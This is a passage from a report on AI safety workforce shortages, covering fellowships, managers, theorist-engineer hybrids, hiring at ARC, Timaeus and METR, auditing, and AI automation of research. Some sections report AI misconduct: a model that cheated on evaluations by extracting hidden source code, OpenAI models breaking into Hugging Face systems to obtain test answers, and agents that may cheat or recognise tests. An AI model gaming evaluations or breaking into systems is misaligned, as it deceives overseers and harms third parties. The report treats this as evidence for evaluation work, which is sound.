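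A shortage of mentors doesn't seem to be keeping these programmes small. Kidd told Haimes that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety, but also that 275 people had applied to mentor in one summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. At least 100 rejected mentors were good enough, and Kidd has passed their names on to other programmes. Zurek also found that many fellowships took fewer people than they had room for.

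But mentoring a fellow takes much less time than supervising an employee. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which could be as little as ten hours over ten weeks. A senior researcher can fit that around a full-time job, but a new employee may need close guidance for a year or more. The field could therefore have enough mentors for its fellowships but far too few supervisors for the people who finish them.

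Some fellows still need supervision after MATS. Haimes, who also works with a fellowship at Apart Research, had met one or two MATS alumni who were technically strong but weaker at forming a hypothesis and testing it rigorously. Kidd acknowledged that mentors differ a lot in how much they help with this, and thought people mainly learn it by trying many hypotheses and finding out which were right.

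If supervision is the limit, we would expect to find more capable people than organisations can take on. Kairos and Constellation reported something similar for research posts, which often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts that required knowledge of AI safety often drew between none and five. But employers had told MATS that they rejected people who needed too much guidance, so they may not have considered all of these applicants qualified.

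Thomas-Walters concluded from Zurek's review that junior researchers are probably the group least likely to be in short supply. On this view, placing another fellow in a job adds little if someone equally good would have taken it. But none of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison between its fellows and the applicants it rejected, so nobody can yet say whether fellowships make people more independent or mostly select those who already were.

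### What a manager is worth

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called manager the most important role it was hiring for and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. It had hired 10 people the year before. The team found the job hard to fill because it wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about its agenda.

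When a member of the team raised this in reply to yams and colleagues, one of the authors estimated what such a manager adds. A manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators and deserves credit for about half of what they produce:

5 × 0.5 = 2.5 employees

10 × 0.5 = 5 employees

The author says this holds only if the organisation could not have hired those researchers without the manager and can find them once the manager arrives. The share of one half is a rough way of dividing credit, and nobody has measured it. If both conditions hold, the manager's arrival makes all the new output possible, worth 5 to 10 researchers, but the organisation pays 6 to 11 salaries for it.

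Another manager is worth much less to a team whose current managers can still take on researchers. Suppose each manager can supervise eight researchers, and a team has two managers. With 12 researchers, the team could add four more before it needed a third manager. Once it had 16, another researcher would get little attention, and a third manager would make room for eight more. The team's greatest need could therefore change from researchers to a manager within six months.

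In a later advertisement, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the company said it had no open manager posts on its interpretability team but was actively hiring research engineers and scientists. It may have found the managers it needed, or promoted them from within. The MATS author had pointed out that many organisations promote managers from within once they have enough people who have been there for over a year and are good with colleagues.

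The field as a whole could still be short of managers. Zurek reports that 80% of people who took part in MATS before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of 2,000 fellows took new research jobs, they would need 160 to 320 more managers, at 5 to 10 researchers per manager. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the whole field has a few thousand researchers, so it would have to find those managers from a small pool in a single year. The true need is probably lower, because Zurek doubts that other programmes do better than 80%, and some fellows already have jobs or go into policy.

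### Whether the field lacks research leaders

In 2024, MATS set out to check the claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leadership, which proved only partly true. Small organisations, yams and colleagues found, usually had a founder's vision or senior advisers to guide them. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations whose leaders had run out of time, and even there people skills often mattered more than insight into research strategy.

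This counts against the strongest version of the supervision argument, at least for 2024. A mid-sized organisation that wants someone to run meetings, settle disagreements and keep projects moving may already have people who can judge the research. By late 2025, MATS was hearing about a wider shortage of senior researchers. The number of juniors had grown in the meantime, but the two sets of interviews were too different to show how much had changed.

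The shortage of people skills should be the easiest of these to fix. yams and colleagues thought such skills were abundant outside the field, and found that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little AI safety experience. But too few were joining the field, and too few technical staff were moving into management. This may be because the people who fit most easily into AI safety culture tend to be weaker managers.

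Zurek suggests another reason: the field gives researchers more status than it gives the people who lead them. In most companies and governments, people compete for leadership posts because these bring better pay and standing. In AI safety, someone who runs an organisation takes on more risk and responsibility but often gets no more reward than a technical researcher. Zurek also points out that a shortage of leaders can be invisible from outside, because when an organisation can't find anyone better suited, a researcher may take over out of duty, which fills the vacancy but leaves the field with one fewer researcher. Zurek has heard of a few organisations that searched for a leader for a long time, and so believes there is a shortage, but found no systematic data on it.

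Frontier labs, at least, pay managers well. Anthropic's listing for *Team Manager, Interpretability*, posted before the team's May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, offered between $320,000 and $485,000.

### Managing people and directing research

Anthropic's advertisement also shows that supervision can be split into two jobs. The company thought that leading a larger interpretability team took too many skills for one person: research, engineering, project management and people management. So it paired each manager with a technical research lead. The manager coached staff, ran recruitment and helped put the agenda into practice, but wasn't mainly responsible for setting the research direction. Anthropic required at least two years of management experience and listed a year of technical experience only as an advantage.

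The MATS author who did the calculations predicted that if a lack of managers seriously held Anthropic back, the company would lower its requirements for candidates. Google DeepMind had already done this by separating people managers from research leads. Anthropic instead raised them in its later advertisement, which had no open posts and called for a background in machine learning or a related technical field. The shortage may have eased, allowing the company to be choosier, or the company may have found that managers needed to follow the research more closely.

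A manager needs some technical knowledge. Kidd compared Amplifiers to technical programme managers in the software industry, and told Haimes that someone who manages programmers without knowing how to code will have a bad time. Most of MATS's research managers have some academic experience, and they come from research, data science, consulting and technology startups. But Zurek notes that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and these jobs rarely require fluency in both theory and engineering.

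Directing research is different from managing people. In the earlier example of the theorist, the engineer and the implausible test scenarios, a good manager would have seen two people get on well and finish an experiment on time, and might never have noticed that it didn't test the idea. A research lead who understands only one side has to trust a colleague about the other, which is how the mistake happened.

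So the shortage of supervisors explains only part of the apparent shortage of hybrids. Where organisations lack managers, as many of the mid-sized ones did in 2024, hiring hybrids wouldn't help much and might take good researchers away from research. Where they lack research leads, they probably need people with both skills, though not very many. The interviewees who wanted 50 Iterators also wanted 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. An organisation with 50 researchers would therefore need one or two hybrids if only the Connectors direct the research, or about ten if every Amplifier works beside a research lead, as at Anthropic.

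A shortage of supervisors can also make employers ask for hybrids they would not otherwise need. A junior theorist needs someone to check the code, and a junior engineer needs someone to explain what the experiment is for. A person who can do both needs less supervision, so an organisation with no supervision to spare will prefer that person even if the work would suit a specialist. An employer with enough research leads can be less demanding. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team had research leads in place and was willing to hire software engineers with no research experience.

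## How the shortage differs between research agendas

The kind of researcher a team lacks also depends on what it works on. A mathematician can spend months on a proof without touching a model, whereas someone testing a model before its release has to build the test quickly and decide in advance what would count as a dangerous result. Employers in these areas advertise for very different people, and some hardly need anyone who combines theory with engineering.

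### Mathematical theory at the Alignment Research Center

Christiano returned to ARC because existing safety methods might fail. As an alternative, ARC proposes predicting what a neural network will do by analysing its mechanism. Researchers normally sample instead, running the network on many inputs and averaging the results.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show the difference. Suppose it receives two random numbers, x and y, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It outputs 3x + 4y if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Someone who estimated its average output from 1,000 random pairs would typically be off by about 0.09. But 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is

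5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

This calculation uses only the neuron's weights, 3 and 4, and never runs the neuron at all.

It gets much harder in a network with many layers, where the neurons' outputs depend on one another and no longer follow bell curves. An algorithm then has to approximate, and ARC wants approximations that can compete with sampling. Sampling easily misses rare behaviour, which is one reason to want an alternative. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a million, a sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including such a case. A method that works from the mechanism might account for the behaviour without an example of it.

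Most of this work is mathematics. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a listing for fellows in the Winter 2026 cohort, lists suggested projects such as developing estimation algorithms for simple networks, finding counterexamples to algorithms proposed by others, and studying the limits of whole classes of approaches. Fewer of the projects involve writing code to check how well an algorithm performs, or asking how the methods could help produce an aligned system. An earlier MATS listing, from before Christiano took over as executive director, included estimating the permanent of a matrix, a problem that involves no neural network. The permanent is a sum of products that takes too long to calculate exactly when the matrix is large.

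On its hiring page in November 2026, ARC wrote that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with machine learning experiments was a plus but not a requirement. The only engineers ARC mentioned were ones who would automate its research with AI, and it had no firm plans to hire any.

ARC also seems to give less weight to engineering than it did before. In its earlier listing for fellows, it preferred people with basic machine learning experience, such as running experiments on small networks. In the later listing, this experience was an optional extra.

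At the same time, ARC stopped requiring fellows to be able to do productive research without a formal problem statement, and listed this ability as a preference instead. It had considered the ability essential because its researchers spend a lot of their time looking for the right way to formalise a problem. Perhaps the agenda had become definite enough for newcomers to start on precise problems, or perhaps too few applicants could show that they had the ability. This ability is closer to a Connector's skill than to an engineer's, and a degree in mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

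Because such people are hard to recognise, ARC usually works with them before offering a permanent post. Most of its team joined as visiting researchers, usually for about 10 weeks, and it sets significantly higher requirements for applicants seeking a permanent post straight away. ARC may learn more about someone in 10 weeks than most employers do in a three-month fellowship, since colleagues can check a proof or counterexample soon after it is produced.

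A researcher fluent in both theory and engineering would probably add little to most of ARC's present work. A theorist with a new estimation algorithm can give an engineer clear instructions to run it and ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing power and compare their errors. If the engineer tests the wrong thing, the theorist is likely to notice. Dividing the work this way would become harder if the algorithms worked on small networks and ARC wanted to extend them to commercial language models, because someone would have to judge which simplifying assumptions still held.

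The people who choose ARC's problems have practical experience. Jacob Hilton, its vice-president of research, has a doctorate in set theory and worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. Christiano used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. ARC may be able to hire pure mathematicians partly because its leaders have this experience.

### Theory tested on models at Timaeus

Timaeus, a non-profit of about 20 people, tests singular learning theory on language models. This mathematical theory concerns models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. It relates the geometry of these settings, such as how quickly errors grow as the weights move away from them, to what a network learns and how well it handles new data.

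The organisation has two main research programmes, spectroscopy and patterning. In spectroscopy, researchers try to find structure inside a trained network by measuring how its parts respond to small changes. In patterning, they choose the structure they want and adjust the weight given to different training data to produce it. One possible use of patterning is to stop a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, from favouring answers because of their formatting.

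Timaeus advertised for research scientists and research engineers, with applications due by 24 January 2026. The scientists needed a strong mathematical background and would also run experiments, on anything from toy systems with a few hundred parameters to models with tens of billions. The engineers needed a strong software background and a record of building research infrastructure. They would turn theoretical insights into research tools and scale experiments up to about 100 billion parameters. Neither role required deep knowledge of singular learning theory.

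The January scientist was therefore a kind of hybrid. By April, when Timaeus advertised again for three scientists and an engineer, it had divided the scientist's job into three profiles:

- An experimentalist understands the theory well enough to follow the research direction, but mainly contributes by running experiments quickly.
- A theorist proves theorems and connects them to predictions that an experiment could test. Programming experience is a plus.
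- A computational statistician improves the sampling methods on which both research programmes depend.

Timaeus expected many of its best candidates not to fit neatly into one profile. The profiles also overlap in the skills needed to hand work from one researcher to the other. The theorist works out what the theory predicts, and the experimentalist can turn a general direction into a detailed plan. Each needs to understand some of the other's work but doesn't need to be able to do it to a professional standard.

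The statistician's job shows that connecting theory and engineering can take skills that belong to neither. Spectroscopy relies on a method that takes random steps through the weight settings near those of the trained network to learn the shape of that region. If the walk is too short or gets stuck, the measurement is wrong, and the team may reject a correct theory. The earlier example of the implausible test scenarios was similar, but here even a good mathematician who was also a good programmer might miss the mistake, because noticing it takes expertise in computational statistics.

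Some of the need for breadth shifts to project leads. Timaeus's engineers report to its director of engineering, while its scientists report to the director of research or to a project's research lead. Someone has to make sure both groups are working on the same question. In April, Timaeus invited expressions of interest from research leads who could identify valuable directions and turn them into concrete projects.

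But Timaeus listed writing, a publication record, and experience supervising students or managing a team as the qualities it especially valued in a lead, and didn't list programming. A lead evidently has to know whether an experiment tests the theory, which takes less engineering skill than building the experiment. Timaeus also wasn't running a dedicated search for leads, so a lead can't have been its most urgent hire.

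Dividing the work this way reduces the number of broad researchers a team needs, but not to zero. If 20 people worked in groups of five, only four of them might need to understand both sides, one to lead each group. A team of three can't divide the work so finely. This may be why the Timaeus research lead who advised newcomers found that everyone at smaller organisations was some blend of scientist and engineer.

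In April, Timaeus considered its main bottleneck to be verification and supervision, since AI assistants were already doing calculations, running experiments and writing code. This makes people especially valuable if they can quickly find errors in work they didn't do themselves, whether it is a derivation or a program. Working with specialists also helps, since each can check the part they know best.

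### Evaluation at METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and what risks this creates. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that it could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but couldn't find enough people. Her remarks appear in 金融界's Chinese report *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* ("Even $500,000 a year can't attract recruits, leaving the AI safety industry short of talent", 2026). METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

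This is unusually direct evidence that an organisation is short of people and not money, but it is less useful for deciding which kinds of people it needs. Barnes described a general shortage. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason internally. Parikh would have liked the field to have ten times as many people.

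On 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a recruiting page on the website of a mathematics video channel, METR challenged visitors to optimise a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on the chips used for AI. Visitors could also try to get a high score by cheating, as long as an AI reviewer didn't catch them. Optimising the kernel takes engineering skill, while cheating convincingly takes modest conceptual work, because visitors have to imagine how a model might exploit a badly designed test.

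That ability matters in METR's ordinary work. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the model repeatedly cheated on complex tasks, sometimes by extracting hidden source code to find the answers. The evaluators had to decide what the test had measured. Recording the scores unchanged would have overestimated the model's skill at the intended tasks, while fixing the leak and discarding the affected runs would have lost evidence about how the model behaves under pressure to succeed.

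People with both conceptual and engineering skill may therefore help most in designing evaluations. What needs to be measured keeps changing as models improve, and a flawed test can still produce a plausible number. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, so evaluation design still depends on people.

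The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, also seems to value people who can both research and build. Zurek found that its job advertisements combined the two skills unusually often.

METR has needed specialists too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI invited METR to help investigate. Late that summer, METR advertised for someone in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins, offering between $402,048 and $578,583. An alignment theorist who could also train models might not know how to reconstruct such an attack.

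In *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile commentary on the advertisement, Ottenheimer (2026) pointed out that METR had just disclosed the theft of one of its access keys. The thief used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. METR may have been short of ordinary security staff as well as researchers.

Ottenheimer also criticised the conditions of METR's investigation. On the first two visits, METR's investigators worked from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they received the full set only on the third visit. Access to models and records can limit even a fully staffed evaluator. A larger team could have read the transcripts faster, but it couldn't have examined material that OpenAI hadn't yet provided.

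METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, but it can't offer company shares, which makes recruitment harder. Chris Painter, its president, thought that clear regulation might persuade more employees of AI companies to join, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If Painter is right, many of the people METR needs already have the skills but work elsewhere. Persuading them to move would be faster than training more researchers, though hiring from another safety team would help METR more than the field.

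### Independent auditors

Some lawmakers want organisations like METR to audit AI companies regularly. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of people with the right skills. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, said very few people could answer both the technical questions and the related questions about a company's internal governance.

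An auditor therefore needs a different combination of skills from the hybrids described so far. The auditor has to understand how a company tested its model, and also has to find out whether the right people saw the results, whether they had the authority to delay a release, and whether the company followed its own policy. A lawyer or an experienced financial auditor might be better at this second task than most alignment researchers.

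How much research judgement an auditor needs depends on what the law requires. Under a law Illinois passed in July 2026, auditors check whether companies kept their own promises. They can often find out whether a company ran a promised test by reading documents and interviewing staff. A federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would also have auditors assess whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. That takes much more research judgement, because the auditor has to know what a test could have missed. A shortage of evaluators would therefore matter far more under the federal proposal than under the Illinois law.

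A bill in Massachusetts would be particularly demanding, because it combines annual compliance audits with independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each evaluation takes eight people three months and the law covers five companies. Three evaluations a year at each company would require

8 people × 3 months × 3 evaluations × 5 companies = 360 months of work

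Even without compliance audits, this would keep 30 people busy all year, nearly as many as METR employs. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that designs standards for audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but didn't consider the problem insurmountable. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a federal bill she was drafting would let the government do some of the work while independent auditors built up their staff.

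Money can still limit hiring at newer organisations, though established evaluators may have more money than suitable applicants. When AVERI launched in January, it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The full target was meant to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per employee per year for all costs, which is less than METR's highest advertised salaries.

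More staff also won't help much if they have to use poor tests. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If capable models had learned to recognise a test, a hundred auditors using it would all reach the same false conclusion. A few people who could invent a better test might help more than another fifty auditors, even though a law would create many more jobs for auditors.

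### Universities

MATS reported in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* that university researchers were more interested in Connectors. This was because they wanted to link current models to the older literature on artificial intelligence.

A lab can use an experimental result as soon as it improves a model, even if no one knows how it relates to research from the 1990s. Academics have more reason to care about that connection, because they are expected to build on earlier work and explain what is new. They also usually have far less computing power than a frontier lab, so choosing a small experiment whose result applies widely is probably more valuable to them.

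Universities are also an important source of researchers for theoretical agendas. ARC's researchers include people with doctoral training in computational complexity, number theory and statistical physics. Timaeus is starting a fellowship that lets tenured academics and other senior researchers contribute without leaving their posts. For both organisations, a mathematician who has supervised doctoral students may be more useful than a programmer with some knowledge of alignment, though that mathematician would be badly prepared to implement safety measures in a commercial model.

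### Where the step from theory to experiment limits the work

Handing work between a theorist and an engineer is riskiest when a bad experiment looks like a good one. This risk is relatively low in ARC's comparisons with sampling, because everyone can agree beforehand on what counts as success. At Google DeepMind, better theory wouldn't stop safety changes from interfering with a model's other requirements.

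The risk is greatest in designing evaluations. It is also considerable at Timaeus, where a faulty measurement can look like evidence against a theory, although specialists with overlapping knowledge may be able to catch the error. Interpretability falls between these cases, because engineers could scale up sparse autoencoders but couldn't determine whether the features were the right ones.

The case for hybrids is therefore probably strongest in evaluation design, but no evaluator has named them as its scarcest staff. METR's complaint is broad enough to fit a shortage of hybrids, engineers or security specialists equally well. The last column of the table is a judgement based on both what the work involves and what employers have said.

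| Agenda | Main work | Whom employers sought, and when | Is the step from theory to experiment the main limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory (ARC) | Algorithms, proofs and counterexamples | Strong theorists, with machine learning experience optional (November 2026) | No, finding the right problem and solving it are harder |
| Theory tested on models (Timaeus) | Deriving predictions and measuring trained networks | Theorists, experimentalists, statisticians and engineers (January and April 2026) | Partly, but overlapping specialists can share it |
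| Interpretability (Anthropic) | Finding and testing features inside models | A manager (April 2024), and later experienced software engineers | Not when scaling up a known method, but possibly when choosing what to measure |
| Implementation (Google DeepMind) | Putting safety measures into a commercial model | People who carry out obvious improvements, mostly software engineers (December 2025) | No, fitting changes into the product is harder |
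| Evaluation (METR) | Designing tests and interpreting what models do in them | More researchers generally (August 2026) and a cyberforensics specialist (September 2026) | Probably, for new kinds of test |
| Independent auditing | Checking companies' tests, conduct and claims | People with both technical and governance knowledge (November 2026) | Only where auditors must judge or invent the tests |
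| University research | Connecting current models to earlier research | Mainly Iterators, with more interest in Connectors than at labs (2024) | Sometimes, depending on the project |

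## How AI tools change which skills are scarce

Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision) now write a lot of code, and their share is growing. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS in late 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features on their own. Much of what employers have said about scarce skills assumes that people write the code. If agents can do most of an engineer's work, the shortage of engineers could disappear, and so could the advantage of a theorist who can also program.

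### What AI systems could do by late 2026

METR's usual measure of progress is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task.

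The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and if that continued for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

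The trend is more certain than the exact figures. METR treats the human time for each task as precisely known, although some times come from a few attempts or from estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

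Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since March 2025 has been above that flat range, so the effect can't explain it.

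Agents do less well on the work that companies actually give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI collected from its own researchers. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam calculated how long a real task can be for agents to complete it 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. The result was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating from METR's chart would have suggested about 11 hours and 5 hours.

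Even so, better agents save people a lot of time on some engineering. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment did not measure how long the task would take without an agent.

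### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI has advanced at least as far in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein ran four computer checks, which all finished without errors the next day (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

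Alpöge had planned to work on the problem since student days, and reported having the idea of combining two quite different approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, then steering the work towards the matching situation in the full problem. Alpöge said Claude then supplied much of the technical argument and "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude suggested how long to make the chain of constructions, called theta lifts, used in the proof. Alpöge admitted to having little mastery of this part of number theory. The earliest step in Alpöge's timeline dates from 6 October, so the work took about six weeks.

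That left people with two jobs. The first was to confirm that the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Rubinstein explained how they match for the five main theorems. The second, understanding the proof, is taking longer. Alpöge released the proof before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove on paper.

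Few users have Alpöge's mathematical ability, and choosing the problem took no taste because it was the most famous one in the subject. Still, the proof shows that AI can do theoretical work at the highest level when a person supplies the direction and a computer can check the result.

### How employers have responded

Farquhar and Shah wrote in July 2026 that Google DeepMind's safety team now allows unlimited use of coding agents in all its engineering interviews. They expect most candidates who choose not to use one to fail. The team mostly cares how productive candidates will be with strong agents. This kind of interview presumably tests whether candidates can divide up a problem, direct the agent and catch its mistakes, much more than whether they remember how to write the code.

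ARC wants to automate its own research. Its researchers already relied heavily on AI when Christiano returned, and he announced that ARC was looking for an automation lead who would be both an engineer and a project manager. The lead would build better tools, organise how the researchers use AI, and secure access to models and computing power. This may be the only such post, since ARC had no firm plans to hire engineers in November, but it is notable for an organisation made up mostly of mathematicians.

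Timaeus expects engineering to become more important as it automates more of its research. Its engineers' duties include designing and building automation tools, and it counts experience supervising coding assistants as a plus. For theorists, a plus is experience with Lean and with tools that translate ordinary mathematics into formal languages like it. Timaeus compares directing AI assistants to supervising graduate students, partly because both involve setting tasks whose answers are easy to check. Applicants who have supervised students or managed research therefore have an advantage, even if their code is unremarkable.

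Employers whose researchers use agents every day still want engineers, though for somewhat different work. One reason may be that researchers run more experiments when each one takes less effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments than before. More experiments need more infrastructure, which someone has to build.

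### Whether taste becomes the scarce skill

Most of the technical organisations in MATS's second study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Looking two to five years ahead, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement, interpersonal skills, and the ability to direct AI systems.

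One of the invented teams from the start of this report had 8 questions and 12 designs a month but could build only 3 experiments. If agents tripled its building capacity to 9, it would complete 8 experiments a month before running out of questions. Its most useful recruit would then be someone who can find good questions, rather than an engineer. A team that was already short of designs would gain nothing from the agents.

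But making experiments easier to run can also make taste less important. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, of which 2 are good, and can test 4 of them a quarter. If it chose at random, it would find 0.4 good ideas a quarter on average, and someone with enough taste to double its success rate would raise this to 0.8. If agents let the team test all 20, it finds both good ideas with or without that person. Taste then matters only for ideas whose value a quick test can't reveal. Many of the largest choices in alignment involve such ideas, including whether to prepare for the failure of today's methods, as Christiano wants to.

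Testing everything is also expensive. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Over 250 working days that would come to $5.75 million, more than ten times the highest salary METR was offering researchers. A small non-profit would have to choose its experiments far more carefully than a frontier lab.

The prediction also assumes that AI won't soon have good taste itself. METR tested something close to this when it asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is like choosing a research direction on a small scale, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what would count as an answer. But models are improving at it. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

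In another of METR's tasks, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had also included a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its pre-release tests of Opus 5.5, along with a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR can score the contest by timing the training, but it has to rely on people's ratings to judge the arguments. Newsroom America points out that this difference affects training too. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

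These tests support the prediction for the near term, but not much beyond it. METR has too few tasks that depend on judgement to fit a reliable trend. The evaluation-design scores depend on what one organisation's staff find useful, and they would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals the same staff would use. If models went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, the premium on taste that employers told MATS to expect could exist in 2027 but disappear by 2030.

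### Whether senior engineers gain

The organisations in MATS's study had already noticed that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones did. Experienced engineers could tell when an agent's code was badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever it produced, and their projects grew into tangled code that someone had to rewrite. MATS concluded that automation might raise the standard people have to meet, because engineering taste and the ability to validate an agent's work would matter more.

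OpenAI's figures fit this. An agent that handles most checks on training runs but fails three-quarters of the hard inference tasks will leave the hard ones to people, and juniors are the least able to do them. Alignment research also needs experienced reviewers because agents can cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so repeatedly when METR tested it, so a researcher who lets an agent run an experiment has to consider whether it cheated to get a good score. A junior who only checks that the program runs would miss the cheating.

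The observation about juniors is a year old, though, and a measure that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. The successors of agents that produced tangled code in late 2025 may write cleaner code, or may review code as well as a senior engineer. MATS relied on interviews and didn't measure how much more the senior engineers achieved. METR's method of randomly assigning people to models would be a good way to measure this, if it compared engineers with different amounts of experience on the same task.

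If MATS is right, the shortage could get worse over time. Engineers learned to recognise bad code by writing and maintaining a lot of code as juniors. Organisations that give this work to agents save money now but train fewer people who could later supervise the agents. The same tradeoff between saving now and training people for later keeps senior researchers scarce.

### Whether AI takes over theory as well

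In both predictions, people do the conceptual work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that less certain. Perhaps AI will do the theory too, and people will only choose the questions and check the answers.

AI systems seem close to automating theoretical work in mathematical agendas. Many of ARC's problems ask for an estimation algorithm, and anyone can test a proposed algorithm by comparing its estimates with the results of sampling. An AI system that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis should be able to make progress on such problems, which is presumably why ARC wants to automate work on them. Other conceptual work, such as choosing a definition of agency, has no such test.

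Christiano worries that AI systems may keep producing "slop" that only looks good in this kind of work. People would then be an even tighter bottleneck, because AI would speed up everything except what they most needed. Even very competent systems might struggle to divide a hard problem into pieces that many copies could work on at once. If they solved a problem in an unfamiliar area, people might not understand the solution quickly enough to trust it.

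Rohin Shah is more optimistic. He told Wiblin that alignment researchers can look at what goes wrong with current models, forecast what will go wrong with the next few, perhaps a year ahead, and then do fairly normal machine learning research to fix it. Because this work looks very much like capabilities research, an AI system that greatly accelerates capabilities research should do the same for alignment, as long as the company is willing to devote the computing power to it. Shah granted that the two differ quite a lot today, but expected the differences to be small by the time AI can automate research.

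The first half of Shah's argument has some support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

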